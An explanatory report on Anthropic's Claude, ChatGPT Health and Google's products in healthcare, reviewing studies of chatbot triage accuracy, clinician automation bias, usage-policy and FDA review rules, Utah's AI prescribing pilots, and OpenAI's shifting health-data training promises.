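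Claude did relatively well in another test of wording. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared chatbots' recommendations with a specialist team's for unruptured aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that haven't burst. ChatGPT tended to recommend treating patients the team would only have monitored, regardless of how the case was worded. Gemini did so only when the case was written in the third person, not in the patient's voice. Claude showed no significant leaning either way. All three still disagreed with the team in at least a fifth of cases.

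Claude doesn't get tired, but it can do worse when it has too much to do at once, as it did when researchers gave it a whole batch of insurance reviews in one session. A patient might cause a similar problem by uploading 20 years of records and asking several questions about them in one chat.

### The Oxford study of patients and chatbots

The largest of these experiments with people tested first opinions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

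The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each group produced 600 responses.

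The models did much better alone than with people:

| Situation | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario | 91–99%, depending on the model |
| The model talks with a participant | 66–73% |
| The participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The control group named a relevant condition a little under half the time, significantly more often than the chatbot users. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. The chatbot users did so in less than 44.2% of cases, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

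Some of the loss happened because people left out important facts. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

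Even when the right condition came up, people often didn't choose it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. The final answers were hardly more accurate, so people were not good at picking the best suggestions.

The researchers then replaced the participants with another language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A company that tested a health chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works for real people.

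The study is limited evidence about Claude in 2026. The models are old, and none was from Anthropic. The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. Newer models may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues doubt that higher test scores alone will close the gap.

It also weakens the case for a chatbot as a first stop more than the case for one as a second opinion. Daniela Amodei uploaded her data, so Claude didn't depend entirely on her description, and she had doctors who could order a test. To test Dario Amodei's claim more fairly, researchers could recruit patients who already had a doctor's diagnosis, let a random half consult Claude, and count how many diagnoses changed for the better or worse and how many extra tests it took. None of the studies described here did this.

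### Tests of urgency advice

In February 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues published the first of two conflicting studies on whether chatbots recognise emergencies. They wrote 60 case descriptions and gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

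ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). It also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to cases people could have handled at home. These figures received a lot of attention, but the 64 emergency responses came from only four case descriptions. Two described a severe asthma attack and accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In an additional test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses.

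Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 cases to six general models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They changed how the patient described the problem and how the model had to answer:

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
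|---|---|---|---|
| Original test wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original test wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Natural wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Natural wording | One of four letters only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The 50% does not clearly confirm the original result, because every one of those answers was scored as "within 24–48 hours" and many advised more urgent care than that. For ketoacidosis with no test results, the models typically told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't check. The scoring system had no category for such advice. A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 answers rated 20 as safe, and disagreed with the original study that the asthma case required an emergency visit.

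The format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it in all 25 attempts when it could write freely. Both Claude models recommended it every time in either format. On the 60 cases, however, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 85.8% on the original test to 76.7% with natural wording and free-text answers, the largest drop of the six models.

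The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But the second study doesn't show that chatbots are safe, since a patient may not follow conditional instructions, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. OpenAI has also changed the product since the first test. The company launched it to users across the United States on July 23, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

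A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in deciding which advice to trust. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 cases in which a chatbot rated a psychiatric emergency as less urgent than it was. The chatbots declared high confidence in all 23 cases, as they did in 95.6% of all rated answers, right or wrong.

### Results in the tools' favour

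In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, GPT-4o also agreed with physicians more often than nurses did when rating how urgently children in an emergency department needed care. Across about 1,500 cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' ratings in 76.1% and nurses matched them in 53.1%. Results varied widely by model, and Grok 3 matched them in only 47.0%. Because the physicians' ratings were the standard, the study doesn't show that GPT-4o would have been safer for the children than nurses.

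Models are also getting better at routine advice. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared models' answers with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening and other preventive care. Newer models agreed with the panel much more often than older ones, and most of the remaining differences occurred because models avoided definite statements.

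Second opinions often concern harder questions. In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, experts rated AI models' advice on managing blood thinners around surgery. Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen scored lower in "grey-zone" cases than in standard ones, while ChatGPT's scores did not differ significantly. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, but it suggests that good results on clear cases may not carry over to the cases that worry patients most.

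### Grading a heart from Apple Watch data

In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, gave ChatGPT Health ten years of his Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health. ChatGPT Health gave him an F based on 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, according to 9to5Mac. His doctor disagreed and said his risk of a heart attack was very low.

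MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report* (2026) adds that the grade varied between F and B when Fowler repeated the question, and that ChatGPT kept forgetting his age and sex. The cardiologist Eric Topol called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless". Claude gave Fowler a C. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reprinted the column, Claude relied on some of the same analysis that Topol had questioned and did not properly account for the limits of the watch's measurements.

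Both companies say their products don't diagnose, but both chatbots gave a detailed assessment. They would have answered better by explaining that watch data can't support an overall grade, and that blood pressure, cholesterol and family history would be more useful.

Fowler's account is one person's experience, as is Daniela Amodei's. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasts Fowler's experience with that of Amy Gleason, a CMS adviser whose daughter has a rare disease. Both accounts can be true, but Fowler's is stronger evidence than most anecdotes because he repeated his questions. He got an F and a B from the same data, which shows that the tool isn't reliably consistent, whereas a single success can't show that a tool is usually right.

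### Security, law and software plumbing

Amodei pointed out that his sister had to collect and upload her data by hand. The average patient might not know how, so people with technical skills could get better care than others. He also suggested that doctors could eventually use Claude to help decide which tests to order. He said a great deal was already possible but "blocked by security, legal, various kinds of software plumbing". The connections to health records that Anthropic launched that month remove part of the obstacle for patients.

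Better access to data can help. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added test results and measurements such as blood pressure to their cases, ChatGPT Health's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%. It recommended unnecessary care for 34.4% of the mildest cases, down from 95.3%. For instance, it told a man with a sore throat to stay at home when his case included a negative strep test.

For emergencies, though, the extra data didn't help. The error rate was 56.2% with it and 46.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one case, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, and ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line message in all 16 versions. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk, the message disappeared from all 16.

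Fowler's experience also fits poorly with Amodei's fourth step. The connection to his watch worked, but the chatbots still misjudged what they could infer from its data. In Bean's study, the participants had free access to capable models and did no better than people with a search engine. Connecting the software is an obstacle, but so are the model's judgement and the way people use its advice.

Anthropic's head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, was more cautious in November. According to Deans, he said that AI that acts for patients instead of only advising them needed better information, validation and safety testing. He also wanted to know how a system responds when a user steers it towards a particular answer.

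### More advice and more appointments

At the same conference the moderator, Christina Farr, asked Mohiuddin what happens when people who consult Claude or ChatGPT then seek appointments, tests or procedures. In many places, patients already wait a long time to see specialists and primary care doctors. If AI advice sends doctors more patients who don't need to be seen, it will worsen the overload that Amodei hopes AI can relieve.

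The evidence on this is mixed. When ChatGPT Health recommended too much care for mild cases, it mostly suggested a scheduled doctor's visit and never the emergency department. But people in Bean's study who used chatbots didn't rate their scenarios as significantly more urgent than the control group did. Neither study measured how many appointments real patients booked.

Mohiuddin replied that a health assistant should help a patient work out whether she needs an in-person visit, which clinician to see, and what her insurance will cover. This help could prevent some wasted appointments, but it requires hospitals and insurers to share up-to-date information.

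Deans argues that counting referrals isn't enough, because a reminder about an abnormal result that a doctor has already flagged differs from a referral based on a vague description of symptoms. Health systems would also need to check whether patients reached the right service and how long they waited. In a simple count, the test that confirmed Daniela Amodei's infection would be one more demand on the system, the same as a cardiology appointment for a healthy man who got an F from his watch.

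## Keeping a human in charge

Anthropic, Optum and Qualified Health have all promised that people will check Claude's work or stay in control of it. Such promises can refer to very different amounts of checking. The uses of Claude described so far fall into four arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the work and Claude assists | The person writes the text or makes the decision, with facts or suggestions from Claude | A clerk looks up a Medicare policy; a scientist searches ChEMBL |
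| A person approves each output | Nothing takes effect until somebody accepts it | Prior authorization proposals, trial protocols, appeal letters |
| A person checks a sample afterwards | Outputs take effect at once, and somebody rereads some of them later | Automatic approvals, if the payer audits them |
| Nobody checks | The output takes effect or reaches the patient without a professional seeing it | A patient asks Claude about her own blood test |

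People may review some of a system's decisions and not others. In Texas, cardiologists review every patient the software flags, but nobody reviews the patients it doesn't flag. The patient with the blood test reads Claude's answer, but she usually can't tell whether it is right.

### Anthropic's rules for health uses

At the January event, Eric Kauderer-Abrams told customers not to let Claude "run open-loop and write clinical trials and communicate directly with FDA", Buntz reported. In engineering, an open-loop system acts without measuring its results and correcting itself. Kauderer-Abrams recommended having Claude draft a protocol for a company's experts to work on, which he said could save them weeks.

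Unlike that advice, the rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* are binding. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" any high-risk recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The customer must also tell the patient that AI helped produce the recommendation.

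High-risk recommendations include diagnoses, treatment changes and interpretations of a patient's test results, as well as decisions on prior authorization, insurance claims and a patient's place in a queue. Exempt uses include general health information, explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given, and internal drafts that aren't the final recommendation.

Where the law allows, a payer can also skip the review for decisions entirely in the patient's favour, such as paying a claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. A payer could let Claude approve the knee replacement automatically, but a qualified person would have to review a denial, a partial approval and probably a pend. The sample skill is stricter and, by default, requires a person to confirm approvals too.

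Insurers had more freedom under an earlier revision, Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, which said that the high-risk requirements applied only to outputs for consumers and not to dealings between businesses. An insurer that used Claude internally could have argued that its reviews were exempt.

The new wording still leaves some cases unclear. If a clinic lets Claude reorder its patients' messages by urgency, Claude may be setting "triage" priority, which requires review first, even if a nurse reads every message the same day. The rules also don't make clear how they apply to a patient who consults Claude about herself. Claude's suggestion that Daniela Amodei had a bacterial infection was an interpretation of one person's medical data, and no qualified person reviewed it before she read it. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to forbid this, since it sells the record connections to individuals.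 Anthropic also doesn't define "meaningfully", so a payer has to decide how much time and evidence a reviewer needs.

### Two minutes per file

Suppose a nurse at a payer reviews Claude's proposed determinations for eight hours a day and has two minutes for each. She reviews 240 a day, and if Claude is right 95% of the time, 12 of them are wrong. In two minutes she can read Claude's summary and perhaps open one cited passage, but she can't search the chart for something Claude missed.

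If she catches half of the errors, six remain. But she will also sometimes overrule Claude when it is right. If she does so in 2% of the 228 correct files, she adds about five errors. The payer then has about 11 wrong decisions instead of 12, after paying for eight hours of review.

If she accepted everything, she would be right in 19 files out of 20 and would never fall behind. Her manager couldn't detect this from the number of proposals she overruled, because a low number could mean either that Claude's proposals were good or that she had stopped checking them. The payer could find out by mixing in some files with known errors and counting how many she caught.

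It could also give her more time for the files that need it. If Claude proposes approval in 144 of the 240 files and the payer accepts those automatically, she has five minutes for each of the other 96. But Claude's mistakes may be concentrated among the approvals. In the Korean study of cancer-drug coverage, it mostly erred by treating incomplete cases as eligible.

Besides time, a reviewer needs access to the chart itself and must be able to disagree without being penalised. If a manager questions every override but never an approval, the reviewer has a strong reason not to use her authority to say no.

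### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that tested for it among 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

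The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, although they didn't have to. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone.

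Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI tool. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

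Time pressure can also make errors from wrong AI advice larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI tool's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images. The tool improved their performance overall, but wrong advice replaced a correct initial judgement at a rate of about 7%. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried.

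Other results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or about 2%. Pathologists adopted a wrong answer to the patient's detriment in only 12 readings. The two results are compatible because the simulated mammogram tool was wrong much more often, in 30% of the later cases. A tool that is rarely wrong causes little harm in total, even if people follow many of its mistakes.

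People may also be less suggestible at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't. This suggests the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but the trial didn't plant errors in them, so it can't show how many mistakes the doctors would have caught.

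### Remedies: judging first and asking for sources

Two obvious remedies are to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's and to make the AI cite its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions about skin diseases unaided, then saw an answer to each from an AI tool called CORA, along with passages from guidelines or a textbook. The doctors rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers.

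Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was wrong and CORA was right | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (77%) | 17 of 50 switched (34%) |
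| The doctor was right and CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (35%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92%) |

The doctors were good at resisting wrong answers that came without convincing evidence, but when a citation looked convincing, most of them gave up a correct answer they had written down minutes earlier. The percentages are rough because the bottom row covers only 48 decisions and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the overall gain may not be due to CORA.

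Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without proving the answer. In the knee case, a hurried reviewer might similarly accept "failed conservative therapy" because it is on topic. Showing the criterion's exact wording beside the quotation would make it easier to see what the quotation doesn't prove.

It may not matter much whether doctors see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone. Writing down a first judgement still lets a hospital count how often its staff change a right answer to a wrong one.

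Explanations don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* describes another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when the tool showed a visual explanation. Chanda's team suggests other designs, untested in the study, such as a tool that warns when its search found only weak evidence or one that requires a specific check before a doctor changes an answer.

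### How device law uses the same idea

The FDA's rules on medical software also depend on whether a professional can check it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need the agency's clearance. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance isn't binding. The agency issued it on January 6 and replaced it on January 29 with a version containing a minor correction, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. The software must meet four conditions:

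1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's chart or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. She can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

Under these rules, a tool that analyzes a radiologist's written report can escape regulation, but one that analyzes the scan itself can't. A tool that lists treatment options for heart failure, based on guidelines and the stage of the disease, can also escape regulation, while one that predicts which heart-failure patients will soon need hospital care counts as a device. The screening in Texas looks more like the treatment list, since it compares charts with guidelines, but its status would depend on the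 details.

The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth condition, the maker describe in plain language how it developed and tested the software, and that the software point out missing patient information. A company that builds a tool on Claude can show the guideline and the relevant lines of the chart, but it may find it harder to explain how a general-purpose model weighed them. It would also need test results for that particular use.

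Urgent uses fail the fourth condition. If software warns that a patient may have sepsis, the doctor probably won't have time to examine the reasons, and the FDA notes that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. A nurse with two minutes per file has a similar problem because of her workload, not the medical task. The guidance is based on the assumption that the intended user has enough time, but a hospital can easily assign too much work for that to be true.

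A larger problem with this rule is that it tests whether the software is meant to let a professional review its reasoning, not whether she does. CORA showed its sources, and the doctors read and rated them, yet they still gave up correct answers. A tool could pass the legal test and mislead its users in the same way.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers can't use this exclusion and meets the definition of a device. The FDA won't necessarily regulate every health chatbot, though, because it has separate policies of not enforcing its requirements for some low-risk software, and because the definition depends on what the maker intends the product to do. This gives Anthropic a reason to describe its record connections as help with understanding results and preparing for appointments. A chatbot sold to diagnose infections would be much harder to keep outside the rules.

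### Loosening review in stages

Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, expects AI to eventually act with less supervision. In November he told the HLTH conference that the gap between answering questions and taking autonomous action "has several steps", Deans reported. A system would first need better information and more testing, and he expected the first autonomous tasks to be low-risk. Mohiuddin said this was his own view of the field, not Anthropic's plans.

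Utah is already trying such a task. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments, with three stages of review:

- **First 100 patients:** a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
- **Up to the 500th patient:** physicians review the decisions afterwards.
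- **Later patients:** a physician checks a weekly sample.

*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments that patients apply to the skin. Acne is a sensible place to start, because most mistakes would be minor and a patient can stop using a cream. But some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, so a rare mistake could still be serious.

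The first stage is too small to rule out rare mistakes. If one prescription in 100 were seriously wrong, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 contained no such error. With 500 prescriptions, the chance would be less than 1%, but the physicians would still have to recognise the errors. They would be more likely to recognise them if they chose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

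Utah had already started a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter first stage of 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would provide hardly any evidence about most of them. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient.

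A company that built Nolla's service on Claude wouldn't be able to move past the first stage. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review a recommendation to start a drug before anyone acts on it, and the exception for favourable decisions doesn't cover prescriptions.

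## How the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google products compare

OpenAI and Google released health products within days of Anthropic's launch. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a first group of individual users on January 7, 2026. The next day, it announced OpenAI for Healthcare, which is for hospitals and developers. Google updated MedGemma, a medical model for developers, around the same time.

These releases include three kinds of product. A consumer service lets people connect their own records to a chatbot. In a service for organisations, the AI company runs the model and signs a BAA so that a hospital or insurer can use it with patients' charts. Developers can copy a downloadable model to computers they control and build their own software around it. Anthropic and OpenAI each released the first two kinds in January, and Google added a service for organisations in November.

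| Product | Intended users | Data it can draw on | BAA | Price | Customers named at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (January 7) | Individuals | Medical records, Apple Health, wellness apps | No | Free and paid plans | None |
| OpenAI for Healthcare (January 8) | Hospitals, developers | Medical research, guidelines, the hospital's own documents | Yes | Through OpenAI's sales team | Eight hospital systems, including HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai |
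| Claude for Healthcare (January 11) | Providers, payers, health-technology companies | Medicare coverage rules, diagnosis codes, the provider registry, PubMed | Enterprise and API only | Part of existing plans | Banner Health, Stanford Health Care, Elevance and others |
| Claude's personal record connections (January 11) | Individuals in the US | HealthEx, Function, Apple Health, Health Connect | No | Pro or Max subscription | None |
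| MedGemma 1.5 (around January) | Developers | Text and images the developer supplies | Not needed with Google if the hospital runs it on its own computers | Free download | None |
| Gemini for healthcare (November 10) | Providers, payers | Epic and Oracle Health records, billing systems, guidelines, Medicare data | Google Cloud's, if it covers the preview | Per seat or by use | Seven, including HCA Healthcare, Northwell Health and Optum |

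The customer lists don't reliably show who uses the new products. Anthropic's list included organisations that already used Claude. Highmark Health, one of the first customers for Gemini for healthcare, was already working with Google Cloud in March, according to MedCity News' *CVS, Humana & More Are Turning to Google's AI Models* (2026).

### One request in three hospital products

The knee replacement request shows how the services for organisations differ. The surgeon's office has to find the coverage rule, find the evidence in the chart, and write the request.

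OpenAI's product helps most with writing. OpenAI (2026) described shared templates for discharge summaries, clinical letters and prior authorization. ChatGPT for Healthcare, the main part of the offering, can also search medical research and read a hospital's policies in systems such as Microsoft SharePoint. OpenAI didn't mention a connection to Medicare's coverage rules, so the clerk might have to supply the relevant rule herself.

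Claude can look up the Medicare rule, but none of the healthcare connectors released in January gives it access to the hospital's record system. The clerk has to paste in the chart, or the hospital's programmers have to build a connection. Gemini for healthcare can read both the chart and Medicare data, so it could probably find the missing physiotherapy notes by itself. It came out ten months after those connectors, and no one has published a comparison of the three products on the same requests.

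OpenAI advertised "models built for healthcare", much as the launch coverage credited Anthropic with specially trained models. OpenAI identified its models as GPT-5.2, which it also offered to other developers. GPT-5.2 had probably been trained on medicine, but it was not exclusive to hospitals.

OpenAI cited a study done in clinics, a kind of evidence that Anthropic lacked. In the study, conducted with Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, an assistant built on an OpenAI model reduced errors in both diagnosis and treatment. That is closer to patient care than a benchmark score. However, the clinics used purpose-built software, so the result is weak evidence of how a general chat tool would perform in an American hospital.

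### Running a medical model in-house

The American Hospital Association's *3 Health Care Takeaways from Google I/O 2025* (2025) describes MedGemma as an open model for medical text and images that could speed up health app development. IntuitionLabs' *Gemini 3 in Healthcare* (2025) covers the newer version, MedGemma 1.5.

If a hospital runs MedGemma on its own servers, no patient data goes to Google and the hospital doesn't need a BAA with Google. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, so its test results stay valid until it changes something. A hospital that tested Claude in January would have had to test it again after each switch to a newer model.

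In return, the hospital has to do work that Anthropic or OpenAI would otherwise do. It must buy or rent the computers, control who can use the model, connect it to records and fix it when it fails. A model small enough for a hospital to run is also likely to be weaker than the best commercial ones. This may not matter for a narrow task, such as the chart reviews that MedGemma sped up at Mount Sinai.

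Google had no direct equivalent of ChatGPT Health in January. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, reported that Google had partnered with b.well, which supplied OpenAI's medical record connections, but had not announced a set of health features for its Gemini chatbot.

### From a separate space to every chat

ChatGPT Health began as a separate area of the app. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that health chats, files and memories from this area would never carry over into other conversations. However, more than 70% of testers' health conversations took place in ordinary chats.

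OpenAI therefore removed the boundary when it launched the feature to US adults on July 23. ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation, for example to consider an allergy when suggesting a restaurant. The change makes the feature more useful but less private. If a user mentions a pregnancy while discussing her blood test, ChatGPT may remember it when she plans a holiday. OpenAI doesn't create memories directly from synced records, but it can create them from conversations about them. Claude keeps connected health data out of its memory, according to HealthEx.

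OpenAI has also loosened the default permissions. In July, ChatGPT asked before using connected data in an answer. Since September, the default for new connections has been "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. That option comes after "Allow read actions" in the menu, so ChatGPT can probably now read records without asking. Users can switch back to "Always ask".

ChatGPT syncs a user's medical records in advance, while Claude requests part of the record from HealthEx when a question requires it. Syncing lets ChatGPT alert the user when a new result arrives, but it also means OpenAI holds more of the record than Anthropic would. OpenAI deletes its copy within 30 days if the user disconnects the source.

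Safety is a larger concern for OpenAI because so many people use ChatGPT. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* describes a lawsuit by a Florida man who says ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in his lungs. He wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. He fell ill in 2025, before ChatGPT Health existed, so the case will mainly be about ordinary ChatGPT.

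Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president for health products, said that its latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests and contrast sharply with the disputed results of Ramaswamy and colleagues. Even if the figures are right, the remaining 1% could be a lot of people, because OpenAI says 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If one in a thousand of them had an emergency (an illustrative figure), ChatGPT could miss up to 3,000 emergencies a week and recommend emergency care unnecessarily to about 3 million people.

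### OpenAI's changing promise on training

OpenAI has changed its promise about training models on health conversations:

| Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| January 7, 2026 | It does not train its main models on conversations in ChatGPT Health |
| Before the July launch | The same, though one answer on a help page adds "by default" |
| July 23, 2026 | It does not train on conversations that use connected data, whatever training setting the user has chosen |
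| Early November 2026 | The help page repeats the July promise |
| November 19, 2026 | It may train on conversations that refer to connected data, depending on the user's settings |

Apart from the phrase "by default," OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* ruled out training unconditionally. Under the current terms, in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, OpenAI still does not train on the synced records themselves. But if a user allows training on her chats and asks why her cholesterol is 240, OpenAI may now train on that conversation, including the number and any family history ChatGPT mentions. It should not do so if she turns off model improvement under Data Controls.

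The notice applies to people who connect records to their personal accounts. OpenAI has separately promised hospitals that it does not train on content they share with ChatGPT for Healthcare. It is less clear whether OpenAI trains on chats from the original separate space, which it moved into a project that keeps the old controls. The help page gives separate memory as an example of those controls but doesn't mention training.

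OpenAI says the change is meant to make ChatGPT a better health assistant. Real conversations could well help with this, since Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people use chatbots. However, OpenAI promised people who connected their records between July and November that their settings wouldn't matter. Training on their earlier conversations would break that promise.

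OpenAI's promise about advertising has also narrowed. In July it ruled out using either connected records or conversations about them to target ads. Its November notice rules out this use only for the synced data and doesn't address the conversations.

Anthropic's January promise not to train on users' health data is now stronger because it did not depend on a setting, though the company's detailed terms have gaps, such as chats that a user rates with a thumbs-up. A patient who wants to keep her results out of training should turn off the training setting in either product before she connects anything.

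Constantin (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini for healthcare puts focus 'back on human health'* that Google says it never uses data from customer organisations to train its foundation models.

### Whether Anthropic put businesses first

Eric Kauderer-Abrams told Fierce Healthcare in January that Anthropic was concentrating on healthcare businesses rather than consumer health apps. But Anthropic launched four connections for personal health data in its announcement that month, and in the same interview he listed consumers among the people the company wanted to serve. The next day, Dario Amodei's main example of Claude's value was his sister using it as a patient.

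The claim is still a fair description of priorities. Anthropic added the personal connections to its existing app, and only for paying subscribers in the United States, while OpenAI built a dedicated health section and included it in its free plan. Most of what Anthropic announced for healthcare, including the coverage database, the billing codes and the BAA, would be little use to patients. Its largest health partnership since then, with Optum, is also with a business.

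Kauderer-Abrams also expected the consumer connections to work where earlier products had failed. Microsoft and Google both launched personal health record services and later closed them. He thought the industry may have been "a bit misguided" in trying to gather every record in one place, and that models could instead connect to scattered systems. But Claude still depends on HealthEx to gather the records, so a patient whose doctor isn't connected has much the same problem as before.

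### Whether it was a race

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have built its January products in response to the other's, even though the two companies made three announcements in five days. Anthropic had launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, and its BAAs could cover the Enterprise app from early December, before ChatGPT Health appeared. OpenAI was already rolling out ChatGPT for Healthcare at eight hospital systems on the day it announced the product. One of them, Boston Children's Hospital, had previously used a custom tool built on OpenAI's models.

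The J.P. Morgan conference is a simpler explanation for the timing than competition, at least for Anthropic, which planned its announcement around the event. Competition may have affected the exact day or wording, but there is no direct evidence of that.

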